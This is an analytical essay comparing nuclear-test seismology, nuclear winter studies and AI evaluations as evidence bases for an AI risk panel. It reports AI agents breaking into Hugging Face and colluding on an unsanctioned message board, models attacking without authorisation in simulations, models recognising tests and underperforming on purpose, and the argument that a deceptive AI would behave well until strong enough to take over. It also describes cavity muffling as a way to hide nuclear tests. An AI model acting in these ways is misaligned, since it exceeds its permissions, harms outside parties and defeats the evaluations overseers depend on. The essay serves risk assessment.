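GSETT-3 began in January 1995 and was nearly a full rehearsal for the treaty. It had a single prototype data centre, in Arlington, and two tiers of stations. Primary stations sent data continuously, and auxiliary stations helped refine the analysis of events the primary network had already detected. The plan was for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations. The group told the Conference on Disarmament that 43 primary and 87 auxiliary stations were sending data in the second year. According to Console, the prototype centre's bulletins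 had listed 99,212 events by the time it closed in February 2000.

The treaty kept this two-tier design, with 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, according to *International Monitoring System* (2021), a map from the CTBTO, which runs the network. The group also helped choose the stations. The planners of GSETT-3 prepared *Recommendation on Auxiliary Seismic Stations for the IMS Network* (1995), published by the Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR, so that the group could recommend the auxiliary ones. The software went to the treaty's data centre in Vienna. NORSAR (1996) called seismic monitoring the most developed of the treaty's four detection technologies and gave the group much of the credit. NORSAR isn't neutral, because its own staff were prominent in the group, but the other technologies certainly had nothing like twenty years of joint trials behind them.

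### From magnitude to kilotons

Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield with a formula of this form:

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

Here m is the body-wave magnitude, which seismologists calculate from the size of the P wave at each station after correcting for distance. One unit of magnitude is a tenfold difference in the size of the wave. The constant a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and b is how fast magnitude grows with yield. Researchers find both by plotting the magnitudes of past explosions against known yields. The National Academies noted in 1997 that Russian and American seismologists had cooperated enough for yields at the major test sites to be known. Peacock (2026), in *Magnitude-yield relation for Soviet Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, derives a new formula from yields that the Soviet Union or Russia has announced.

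The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), the National Academies' review of the monitoring system, gives this formula for places such as eastern Kazakhstan, where P waves travel efficiently:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

Because log₁₀ 1 is 0, a one-kiloton explosion in hard rock has a magnitude equal to a, which is 4.45. In Nevada the rock weakens P waves more, so a is only 4.05, and a magnitude of 4.45 would mean about 3.4 kilotons.

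Seismologists had to learn about these regional differences from explosions. In December 1961 the United States set off a three-kiloton device in salt in New Mexico, and the waves were larger than those from a five-kiloton test in Nevada. The New Mexico explosion's calculated depth was about 130 km, far too deep for a bomb, but its true depth was about 350 metres. The negotiators of 1960 had not allowed for such differences. Both sides were willing to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which American experts took to mean about 20 kilotons. At the main site the Soviet Union later used for underground tests, that magnitude would have meant about 2.5 kilotons.

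Now suppose that someone sets off the same one-kiloton bomb in a large underground cavity that shrinks the seismic waves by a factor of 70. Since log₁₀ 70 is about 1.85, the magnitude falls from 4.45 to 2.6. To a seismologist this looks like an ordinary explosion of about 14 tons. (For explosions this small the Council sets b to 1, so the size of the wave is proportional to the yield.)

The muffled explosion is also much harder to pick out from the background. The Council says that about 21 seismic events a day exceed magnitude 4, and that the number grows about tenfold with each unit of magnitude below that. By this rule, about 7 events a day are stronger than the ordinary one-kiloton explosion and about 500 are stronger than the muffled one. In 2012 the Council put the limit of detection at magnitude 3.8 for distant stations and 2.8 for stations within 1,600 km. The ordinary explosion is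 well above both limits, and the muffled one is slightly below the lower limit. Coverage is better in some places, such as Novaya Zemlya, the Russian test site in the Arctic, where the treaty's network can detect an explosion of 15 tons.

### The muffled explosion

In an ordinary underground test, much of the energy melts and deforms the surrounding rock, which generates strong seismic waves. In a big enough cavity, most of the energy instead raises the pressure of the gas inside, and the rock springs back undamaged. Seismologists call this decoupling. Albert Latter and other physicists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out the theory at the end of the 1950s and calculated that a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. The American panel on seismic improvement thought a factor of ten was more likely. Bethe, who supported a test ban, presented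 the theory to the Soviet delegation with Latter in 1959 and recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned". One of them replied that a large cavity might even strengthen the signal.

Nobody had tried it with a nuclear bomb, and very few people have since. The National Research Council counted three relevant explosions:

- *Sterling (1966).* The United States set off 0.38 kilotons in Mississippi, in a salt cavity left by Salmon, an earlier 5.3-kiloton explosion. The signal was about 72 times weaker than it would have been in solid salt, give or take 8. Just before the test, a computer model had predicted a factor of about 125.
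- *Azgir (1976).* The Soviet Union set off 8 to 10 kilotons in Kazakhstan, in a cavity 74 metres across that a 64-kiloton explosion had left in salt. Stations as far away as Canada recorded it.
- *Mill Yard (1985).* The United States fired a small device in a cavity in soft rock in Nevada. Researchers still don't know how much the cavity muffled it.

The 64-kiloton explosion at Azgir had a magnitude of 6.06. The nine-kiloton explosion in the cavity was about a seventh as large, so without the cavity it would have had a magnitude of about 5.2 at the same depth. Its actual magnitude was 4.06, which makes the muffling factor about 14, within the Council's range of 12 to 15. The cavity was too small for full muffling, since one of that size can fully muffle only about five kilotons. Computer models had overestimated the muffling once before, and even after researchers adjusted them to match Sterling,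 they gave a factor of 50 to 65 for Azgir.

The factor of 70 in the worked example therefore comes from a single nuclear explosion with less than half the example's yield. The Council knew of no muffled nuclear test in a salt cavity that miners had dug or dissolved. For hard rock, it relied on chemical explosions of up to about ten tons, which gave factors of 20 to 40.

Later panels nevertheless came to fairly firm conclusions. In 2002 a panel of the National Academies found only two plausible ways to hide a test, muffling it in a cavity or disguising it as a mining blast. The panel thought either would be difficult, with a significant chance of detection unless the yield was very low. The Council's seismologists went further in 2012, arguing that tests of 1 to 10 kilotons with the seismic signal muffled by a factor of 50 to 100 were "not credible" for the countries that concerned the United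 States, and that existing monitoring would probably detect them. They thought a country determined to avoid detection would have to assume a factor of 10 to 20 in hard rock and keep the yield below half a kiloton.

Much of their case was about engineering. To fully muffle a one-kiloton explosion in salt, a country needs a cavity about 50 metres across and a kilometre down. If it dissolves the salt with water, it has to get rid of enormous amounts of brine without anyone noticing. Radioactive gas can also leak through cracks. Past Soviet explosions left eight salt cavities big enough for a kiloton, but all are in what is now Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan. The muffling is also weaker at high frequencies. For one kiloton, the muffling factor drops to about 30 at 15 cycles per second, a frequency nearby stations often record.

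These are good reasons, but they support an expert judgement rather than a measurement. The Council acknowledged that people had held strong views on both sides for fifty years. Its judgement is more convincing because the lack of data is also a problem for a government that wants to cheat. That government can't find out what factor it will get without running the test, and if it counts on 70 and gets 14, much of the world will detect the explosion.

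### Checking the network against real tests

North Korea's nuclear tests of 2006 and 2009 showed how the network performed on explosions that weren't arranged to test it. The treaty organisation was still building the network, and the number of certified stations, of all types, rose from three in October 2000 to 264 by February 2011. Even so, the Council reports that both tests were easy to detect, locate and identify as explosions.

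North Korea announced both tests, however, and it has no known salt deposits in which to dig a large cavity. The detections are therefore good evidence about ordinary tests but provide almost none about muffled ones. Identifying tests that a network missed also requires the testers' own records. After the Cold War, researchers were able to check the recordings of NORSAR's array in Norway against American and Soviet test records, and "NORSAR had them all," according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO).

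Premise 1 is therefore largely true of the Group of Scientific Experts. Its members studied a known physical signal. Countries carried out more than 1,500 underground nuclear tests in the three decades after the early 1960s, and thousands of earthquakes helped seismologists calibrate their instruments and their maps of the Earth's interior. The group had to rely on estimates only for deliberate evasion. An AI panel would also have to account for evasion, since AI systems can behave differently when tested, but it would not have a comparable record of ordinary cases to start from.

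The premise fits the experts of 1958 much less well. They had data from one explosion and a theory about first motion that proved unreliable, yet their report was enough for three nuclear powers to open negotiations that October. A year later the scientists had better data but could not agree on what it meant. Measurements clearly helped the seismologists get the right answer eventually, but governments began to listen when there were still few measurements, and having more did not at first make governments trust each other's experts.

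## What can be measured about AI systems that do not yet exist

Premise 2, that an AI panel has no measurements of the systems it would judge because nobody has built them, is literally true. But researchers can measure today's systems, and the results might help a panel judge future ones. In 2026 a panel can draw on trends in AI capabilities, controlled trials with people, real-world incidents, and evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do, usually run before its release. The value of this evidence depends on how well it carries over to more capable systems.

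### Trends in capability

The best-known trend is in the length of tasks that AI agents (systems that act on their own, using software tools) can finish. METR, an American research organisation, gives agents software and research tasks and rates each task by how long a human expert takes to do it. The United Nations panel reports that, for the leading systems, this length has been doubling every four to seven months. A chart in its report shows it doubling every 6.6 months at first and every 4.6 months since October 2024.

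If a system can now complete tasks of length L, and the length doubles every d months, then after t months it will be:

L × 2^(t/d)

Suppose L, the length of task a system can complete, is four hours. If L doubles every four months, it will double six times in two years and reach 256 hours, which is more than six working weeks. If it doubles every seven months, it will reach about 43 hours, or one working week. The reported range of doubling times therefore leads to a sixfold difference after two years. The trend may also break. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow down, continue or accelerate dramatically before 2030.

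Like the record of CFC levels in the atmosphere, this trend tracks a possible cause of harm rather than the harm itself. Chemists could use reaction rates to estimate roughly how much ozone a given amount of chlorine would destroy, but nobody can make an equivalent estimate for AI. Researchers don't know how long a task a system must be able to complete before it becomes dangerous, or whether task length is even the right thing to measure. Computing power has the same problem. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would ban using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train an AI system. They write that they chose a cautious limit because nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities.

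Tests also become less useful as models improve. The UN panel says the best models now score around 95% on a test of PhD-level science, up from 36% in 2023. Once several models get nearly everything right, researchers can't use the test to tell which is better. Models may also have memorised answers that were in their training data. To continue tracking the trend, researchers have to keep building harder tests, which are more expensive, and the panel says few organisations have invested enough in this.

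### A trial with novices

A high test score doesn't show that a model would help anyone do harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much help novices actually get from AI models, which had already beaten experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

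The trial took place in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught either group the methods, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

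The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that together model how a virus is made from its genetic sequence. The tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a kind common in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing the cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The researchers split the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, novices with AI were estimated to be about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

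That range runs from slightly reducing the chance of success to more than doubling it. It is wide because very few people completed all three tasks. Experts and forecasters surveyed beforehand had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to do so. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It therefore provides decent evidence against a very large effect but only weak evidence against a modest one.

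Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas experts write the questions in most biology tests. The models often proposed incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so the full task would be harder. However, people with more practice at using AI might have got more help from the same models.

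Evidence from a trial like this also arrives slowly. Participants started on 26 June 2025 with models such as OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 came out while they were still working. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. At the rates the UN panel reports, that is long enough for task length to double once or twice. Those rates are for software and may not apply to biology, but the models were old by the time the paper came out. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

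The trial would be hard to speed up much, because its value as evidence comes from people doing real laboratory work for weeks and independent staff checking the results. A panel that wants evidence close to the harm will often have to accept evidence about last year's models.

### Simulated networks

Tests that need no human participants are much faster. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) appeared less than three weeks after the institute tested the newer model. The institute, a British government research organisation, builds simulated company networks and instructs AI models to break into them. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. The institute has since built harder simulations. Zero Energy, the hardest, has stronger security and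 no deliberately planted way in.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models, listed here from oldest to newest.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

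The network had taken five months to design, build and secure. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that they had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

An attack is a chain of steps, which may partly explain how one model can always fail and its successor always succeed. On short, separate tasks, the security company Irregular found much smaller differences between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the older model scored 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting software flaws, and the newer one scored 100% on both. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and failing any of them ends it. A model that succeeds at each step with probability p completes the attack with probability p²⁰, which is about 4% when p is 85% and about 82% when p is 99%.

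This formula shows how a modest improvement on each step can turn near-certain failure into likely success, although real attacks don't follow it, because a model can retry a step and some steps are much harder than others. A panel should therefore not be much reassured when a model fails a long test completely, because its successor may pass. Scores on the individual steps can give the panel earlier warning, if it knows what the steps are.

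The result is limited evidence about real companies. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of defenders may matter a lot, because an attacker presumably has less need for evasion when nobody is watching. Evasion was the one skill that had hardly improved in Irregular's tests, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% and GPT-6 Astra 52%.

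Irregular also concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Yet the same model beat the institute's hardened network in every completed run. Both findings may be right, since the targets differed, but testers evidently don't all mean the same thing by "hardened". OpenAI also uses the word to define "Critical", its highest risk level for cyber abilities. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. An international panel would have to agree on what counts as hardened before it could compare results from different countries, much as American and Soviet seismologists needed a common magnitude scale.

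Test results probably carry over to the real world better in cybersecurity than in biology, because cybersecurity work happens entirely on computers. There is already some evidence of this. The United Nations panel reports that the developers of the Firefox web browser used to fix 20 to 30 security flaws a month. In April 2026, with advanced AI models helping to find flaws, they fixed 423.

### Models that recognise tests

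The Zero Energy test measured whether models can break into a network when told to. A panel would also want to know whether they tend to do so without permission. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test of that tendency. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target gets from someone else. The institute asked models only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. It used other AI models to simulate everything the tested models encountered, so their actions had no real effects. GPT-6 Astra attacked without authorisation more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, so it would have been wrong to assume that the new model would behave at least as well as they did.

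A test of a model's tendencies works only if the model behaves as it would outside the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. The UN panel warns that a model could also deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous abilities, whether or not people instruct it to.

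This affects some results more than others. A model can't fake a break-in, so the Zero Energy runs show that GPT-6.2 Astra has at least that much ability under those conditions. But when a model fails, it may not have tried. Tests of what a model tends to do can err in either direction. A model that recognises a simulation might behave well because it is being observed, or attack freely because nothing in the simulation is real.

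METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two ways METR checked its results when it assessed GPT-5 before release. It used AI to review the model's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. However, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answers, and the checklist works only if the developer is honest and thorough.

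### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents did in reality what the institute later tested in simulation. Over several days, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working on a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), the agents pursued goals that none of them could have achieved alone. An evaluation that tests one agent at a time would miss this kind of collaboration.

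The break-in is a recorded harm, but it is evidence of only some components of a lasting loss of human control. Agents ignored the limits people had set, coordinated in large numbers and attacked an outside company. To escape human control permanently, they would also have to keep operating while people tried to stop them.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, to let independent researchers investigate the worst. Without a log, a rising count would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that models are behaving worse, that people are using more agents, or that people are looking harder for problems.

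Outsiders also have trouble finding out why an incident happened. According to The Decoder, OpenAI explained that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. METR's three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices to form an independent view of how the agents had behaved. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover earlier incidents during training or a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR took no payment and said that, apart from exceptions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

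This is far better than relying on a company's own account, but it is very different from monitoring ozone or nuclear tests. CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere and seismic waves cross borders, so a suspicious government can take its own measurements. Hugging Face could examine the attack on its own systems, but OpenAI held the records of what the agents were trying to do. A rival government that doubted METR's findings would have no independent way to check them.

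### Does evidence from weaker systems carry over?

Some people fear superintelligence most, an AI system that exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one. Whether premise 2 is a serious problem for a panel depends largely on how much the panel can learn about superintelligence by studying weaker systems.

One view is that measurements of current systems can reveal a lot about future ones, because a panel doesn't have to predict superintelligence directly from today's systems. Governments will mostly ask about the systems due in the next year or two, and those will probably resemble the current ones. METR meant its assessment of GPT-5 to apply to near-future models as well. A panel could use one generation to predict how the next will behave, check the prediction when the new models arrive, and correct its methods. Some dangers that were once hypothetical are also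 now being observed. A few years ago there was no known case of AI agents hacking a company without being asked to, and now there is an investigation of one. The component evidence about CFCs built up in much the same way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more pessimistic. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute base their treaty proposal on this concern. They expect the hardest problems to appear only once AI is so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure, which would make it impossible to study those problems safely in advance.

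The argument is strongest when it comes to good behaviour. A weak system with bad aims would gain little by trying to seize power, because people would notice and retrain it. If it understood this, it would behave well until it was strong enough to win. Researchers would therefore see good behaviour whether its aims were good or bad. In terms of probability:

odds of good aims after a test = odds before × P(good behaviour if aims are good) / P(good behaviour if aims are bad)

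Suppose an assessor thinks an AI system is equally likely to have good or bad aims. If a system with good aims always passes the test and one with bad aims passes 99% of the time, a pass raises the probability of good aims from 50% to only about 50.3%. More tests add very little if a system with bad aims would pass them all for the same reason.

The history of ozone research partly supports this argument. Models failed to predict the Antarctic ozone hole because they left out reactions that became decisive in extreme cold. An AI system that can overpower its makers might likewise be in a situation that no earlier system has been in.

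However, Scher and colleagues also treat today's misbehaviour as evidence. They point out that current models lie to users and exploit unintended solutions despite their developers' best efforts, and that people can easily get around the safeguards. They argue that developers who can't solve these easier problems are unlikely to solve the harder ones in time. This is consistent with the rest of their argument, since developers who fail at an easy problem will probably fail at a harder one, even though success at the easy one would prove little. They therefore accept that evidence of danger in weaker systems carries over to stronger ones. Even on their view, an AI panel could usefully report such evidence, although it couldn't show that a much stronger system would be safe.

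The pessimistic argument also depends on badly aimed systems waiting before they act. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not wait, and people found out. If such systems usually act too early, there will be failures that humanity can survive and learn from. Scher and colleagues would reply that this period may be short, because they think that once AI can do AI research, it might produce substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years. The results of a trial like the one with novices, which took nearly eight months from first session to publication, could then come too late.

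Successful predictions would be the most useful evidence that findings from one AI model carry over to the next. Before a new model arrives, researchers could write down what they expect it to do, based on tests of its predecessor, and then compare those predictions with test scores, trials and real incidents. The record so far is mixed. The Zero Energy results surprised the institute that built the network, but OpenAI had said before GPT-6 Astra came out that its own early tests could not rule out the Critical level.

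Better methods for looking inside models would also help. The UN panel describes classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it is being honest. Researchers could train a model to hide an aim and see whether colleagues who don't know the aim can find it. If such methods kept working as models became more capable, a panel would no longer have to rely only on behaviour, which a system with the wrong aims could control.

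Yudkowsky and Soares's view would gain support if these methods worked on several generations of models and then suddenly failed, or if a model passed every test and then misbehaved as soon as it had more access or less supervision. The strongest confirmation would be a system that overpowered its makers, but no panel could then report it.

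## Nuclear winter: assessing a catastrophe part by part

Premise 3 is that a panel cannot reach findings that rival states accept unless it has measurements of what it judges. Nuclear winter is a good first test of this premise because it has never happened and scientific panels have been assessing it since the early 1980s. The early assessments concerned a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, so the governments with the most reason to read them were each other's main rivals.

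### From warheads to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion gives off a flash of heat that can ignite things kilometres away. The blast wave puts out some of these fires and starts others by wrecking buildings. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the fires can merge into a firestorm with a strong column of rising hot air if there is enough to burn and the weather is right. Burning buildings, vehicles and fuel produce soot, which is very dark and absorbs sunlight.

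The effect on the climate depends mostly on how high the soot goes. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain and settling remove particles within days or weeks. The stratosphere begins at about 12 km, above the rain clouds, so particles there can last for years. Soot can reach the stratosphere even if the fire doesn't carry it that high, through a process called self-lofting. Sunlight heats the soot, the soot heats the air around it, and the warm air rises and takes the soot with it.

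Once in the stratosphere, the soot spreads around the world and absorbs sunlight that would otherwise warm the ground. Land cools quickly, while the oceans cool more slowly but may stay cold for decades after the smoke has gone. Rainfall drops and growing seasons shorten. The smoke and the nitrogen oxides from the explosions also destroy ozone.

Hunger would probably cause the most deaths. Robock, Xia and Mian (2026), in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, review the estimates, several of which are their own. In one study, 5 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere cut world production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans by about 12% in the first year, far more than the worst natural variation on record. With 150 million tonnes, from a war between the United States and Russia, about 6 billion people would die of famine. That estimate assumes that international trade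 stops, that people eat half of the world's livestock in the first year, and that each country gives full rations to as many people as it can feed and nothing to the rest. These assumptions are guesses about what governments and hungry people would do, so climate models can't test them.

### Six factors and their errors

Multiplying six factors gives the mass of soot that reaches the stratosphere:

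soot = warheads × area burned per warhead × fuel per area × share burned × soot per tonne of fuel × share lofted

Here is an example for a regional war.

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Warheads | 100 |
| Area burned per warhead | 13 km² |
| Fuel per area | 220,000 tonnes per km² |
| Share of the fuel that burns | 90% |
| Soot per tonne of fuel burned | 0.025 tonnes |
| Share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere | 80% |

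The product is about 5.1 million tonnes. The number of warheads and the area burned follow *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts* (Toon, Turco and colleagues, 2007), which assumes that each bomb has a yield of 15 kilotons and burns as large an area as the Hiroshima bomb did. It also assumes 11 tonnes of fuel per person, or 220,000 tonnes per km² in a district with 20,000 people per km². The other three values are round numbers for illustration.

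How much sunlight would 5 million tonnes block? If the soot forms an even layer and the sun is overhead, the share of sunlight that gets through is:

e^(−k × m)

Here m is the mass of soot above each square metre of ground, and k is the area of sunlight that one gram of soot absorbs. Measurements in Hobbs and Radke's *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* imply that k is about 6 square metres per gram. One hemisphere has an area of about 255 million km², so 5 million tonnes of soot spread over it would put 0.02 grams above each square metre. Multiplying by 6 gives 0.12, and e^(−0.12) is about 0.89, so the soot would block about 11% of the sunlight. For 150 million tonnes, the exponent is −3.5, and the soot would block about 97%.

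This calculation is rough, because a low sun shines through more soot and loses more light, while winds would thin the layer by carrying some of the soot into the other hemisphere. But it shows that the effect levels off, since thirty times as much soot blocks only about nine times as much light. According to Robock, in *Climatic Consequences of Nuclear Conflict*, an early simulation of the largest scenario, with 150 million tonnes of soot, assumed that Russia and the United States would use their entire arsenals. The National Academies think that about half is more likely. If half the warheads produced half the soot, those 75 million tonnes would still block 83% of the sunlight.

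The uncertainty in the six factors is a bigger problem. Suppose each one is uncertain by a factor of two, so that the true value may be half the estimate or double it. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and they will partly cancel. The combined uncertainty is then:

2^√6 ≈ 5.5

If all six inputs are off by a factor of two in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 2⁶, or 64. If the errors are independent, an estimate of 5 million tonnes of smoke would mean somewhere between 0.9 and 27 million tonnes, which would block between 2% and 48% of the sunlight. With a factor of 64, the range runs from 0.08 to 320 million tonnes, or from almost no darkening to almost total darkness.

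The errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A district with more fuel than expected would probably also burn hotter, and a hotter fire lifts smoke higher. Anyone who overestimates the fuel in a city may therefore overestimate three of the six factors.

### Eruptions, forest fires and old cities

Different kinds of evidence support different parts of the chain. Volcanic eruptions are the main analogue for the cooling. After the Indonesian volcano Tambora erupted in 1815, crops failed in Europe and North America, and people remembered 1816 as the year without a summer. But volcanic particles are light in colour and, as Robock points out, absorb too little sunlight to rise higher, so they fall out of the stratosphere much sooner than soot would.

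Forest fires provide direct evidence of self-lofting. Schiff, in *Nuclear Winter Update*, cites satellite data on the Canadian fires of 2017, whose soot lofted itself to at least 20 kilometres. This is good component evidence, because nuclear winter would involve the same process in the same part of the atmosphere. It doesn't show how much soot a burning city would send up.

The National Academies report that it is unclear whether the fires in Hiroshima and Nagasaki had any global effect, and they warn that old urban fires may be poor analogues because building materials, city layouts and fire safety have changed. Researchers know more about how much fuel there is in a forest than in a modern suburb. They also know little about how rubble burns, and nuclear bombs would turn many buildings into rubble.

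The middle of the chain, from fuel to lofted soot, is therefore the weakest part. The 1991 Gulf War provided an unplanned test of it.

### The Kuwait forecast

In January 1991, during the Gulf War, the Iraqi army began setting fire to oil wells in Kuwait. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who had helped develop the theory of nuclear winter, used it to forecast the effects publicly. Zimmer (1992) recounts that Sagan told a television audience to expect effects much like those of Tambora, with farming at risk in South Asia and perhaps across much of the Northern Hemisphere. *A Weapon Beyond Control* (1991), an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, also warned that self-lofting smoke might cover 20% to 40% of the hemisphere. It acknowledged that this was uncertain but argued that it was likely enough to affect both sides' war plans.

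Other scientists expected much less. According to *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted*, the British Meteorological Office and researchers at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, forecast a small effect on global temperatures, with possible cooling nearby.

Hobbs and Radke measured the smoke from two aircraft between 16 May and 12 June, when about 4.6 million barrels of oil were burning each day. The thickest smoke let only about 10% of the sunlight through, and Zimmer reports that Bahrain had its coldest May on record. But the smoke never rose above 6 km, and the Asian monsoon did not fail. Hobbs and Radke concluded that the global effects were probably insignificant, for four reasons:

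- The fires gave off less soot than expected, about a twentieth of some worst-case predictions.
- The smoke was not as black as expected, partly because it contained a lot of salt, so it absorbed less sunlight.
- It stayed far below the stratosphere, which begins at about 13 km in that region.
- Water condensed easily on the particles, so rain probably washed them out within days.

All four errors made the forecast too severe, so they could not cancel one another. A long calculation can go badly wrong this way even when no single error is absurd, though here one of the errors was large on its own. Recent calculations of nuclear winter had assumed that burning oil turns 3 to 10% of its mass into soot. The figure was only 0.3 to 0.6% for the combined smoke from the wells, and 1.6% and 2.8% for two burning pools of oil, which Hobbs and Radke considered more like the oil fires of a nuclear war.

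The Kuwait fires did not disprove nuclear winter. They were hundreds of separate small fires, none hot enough to push smoke through the stable layers of air above the desert, as a burning city might. Richard Turco, who made the Kuwait forecast with Sagan and the chemist Paul Crutzen, told Zimmer that comparisons with nuclear winter were irrelevant, since Kuwait produced less than 1% as much smoke as a full nuclear war would. That is a fair defense of the theory, but Turco had used the same methods for both forecasts, and they had exaggerated the effects of the Kuwait fires, the only case anyone could check.

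A panel might have handled the forecast better by reporting the whole range of published predictions, which ran from a ruined monsoon to almost no effect and included roughly what happened. Turco complained that on television "all the contingencies get dropped out". Governments presumably also heard the most frightening prediction first.

### From Turco's model to the United Nations

For decades, scientists studying the global effects of nuclear war concentrated on radioactive fallout, dust and ozone loss, and gave little serious thought to smoke. In 1982 Crutzen and John Birks estimated that fires after a large war could put 200 to 400 million tonnes of particles into the air over half of the Northern Hemisphere.

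A year later Turco, Toon, Sagan and two colleagues published *Nuclear winter*, which predicted freezing temperatures on land and light levels as low as a few percent of normal. They used models built for volcanic eruptions and called their results "necessarily imprecise". Their baseline was a 5,000-megaton war (a megaton is a thousand kilotons). In the model, this war produced about 225 million tonnes of smoke, about 30% of it black carbon, and inland temperatures fell to about −23°C. Their simple model was one-dimensional and spread the smoke evenly over the whole hemisphere from the first moment, as Physics Today explained. Soviet scientists published their own model study in the same year.

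The US Department of Defense had already requested and funded an assessment by the National Academy of Sciences. The result was the National Research Council's *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985). The committee of 18 included Turco, Toon and Birks, two retired vice admirals, and a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. In the baseline case, a 6,500-megaton war produced 180 million tonnes of smoke and cooled the land by 10 to 20°C within a few weeks. Across all cases, the smoke ranged from 20 to 650 million tonnes. Frank Press, the Council's chairman, wrote in the preface that much of the basic information "simply does not exist" and that the report could only be an interim statement. The committee drew partial conclusions where it had data and described the gaps.

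The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), a body of the International Council of Scientific Unions, then published an international study in two volumes, in 1985 and 1986. One covered the atmosphere and found cooling in much the same range as the Council's earlier estimate, and the other covered farming and ecosystems. The UN General Assembly asked for its own study in 1985 and received it in 1988. Diaz-Maurin (2024), in *UN to conduct new study of the broad impacts of nuclear war*, summarises the 1988 study as finding that nuclear winter and other climatic effects would put every country in extreme danger, including those far from the explosions.

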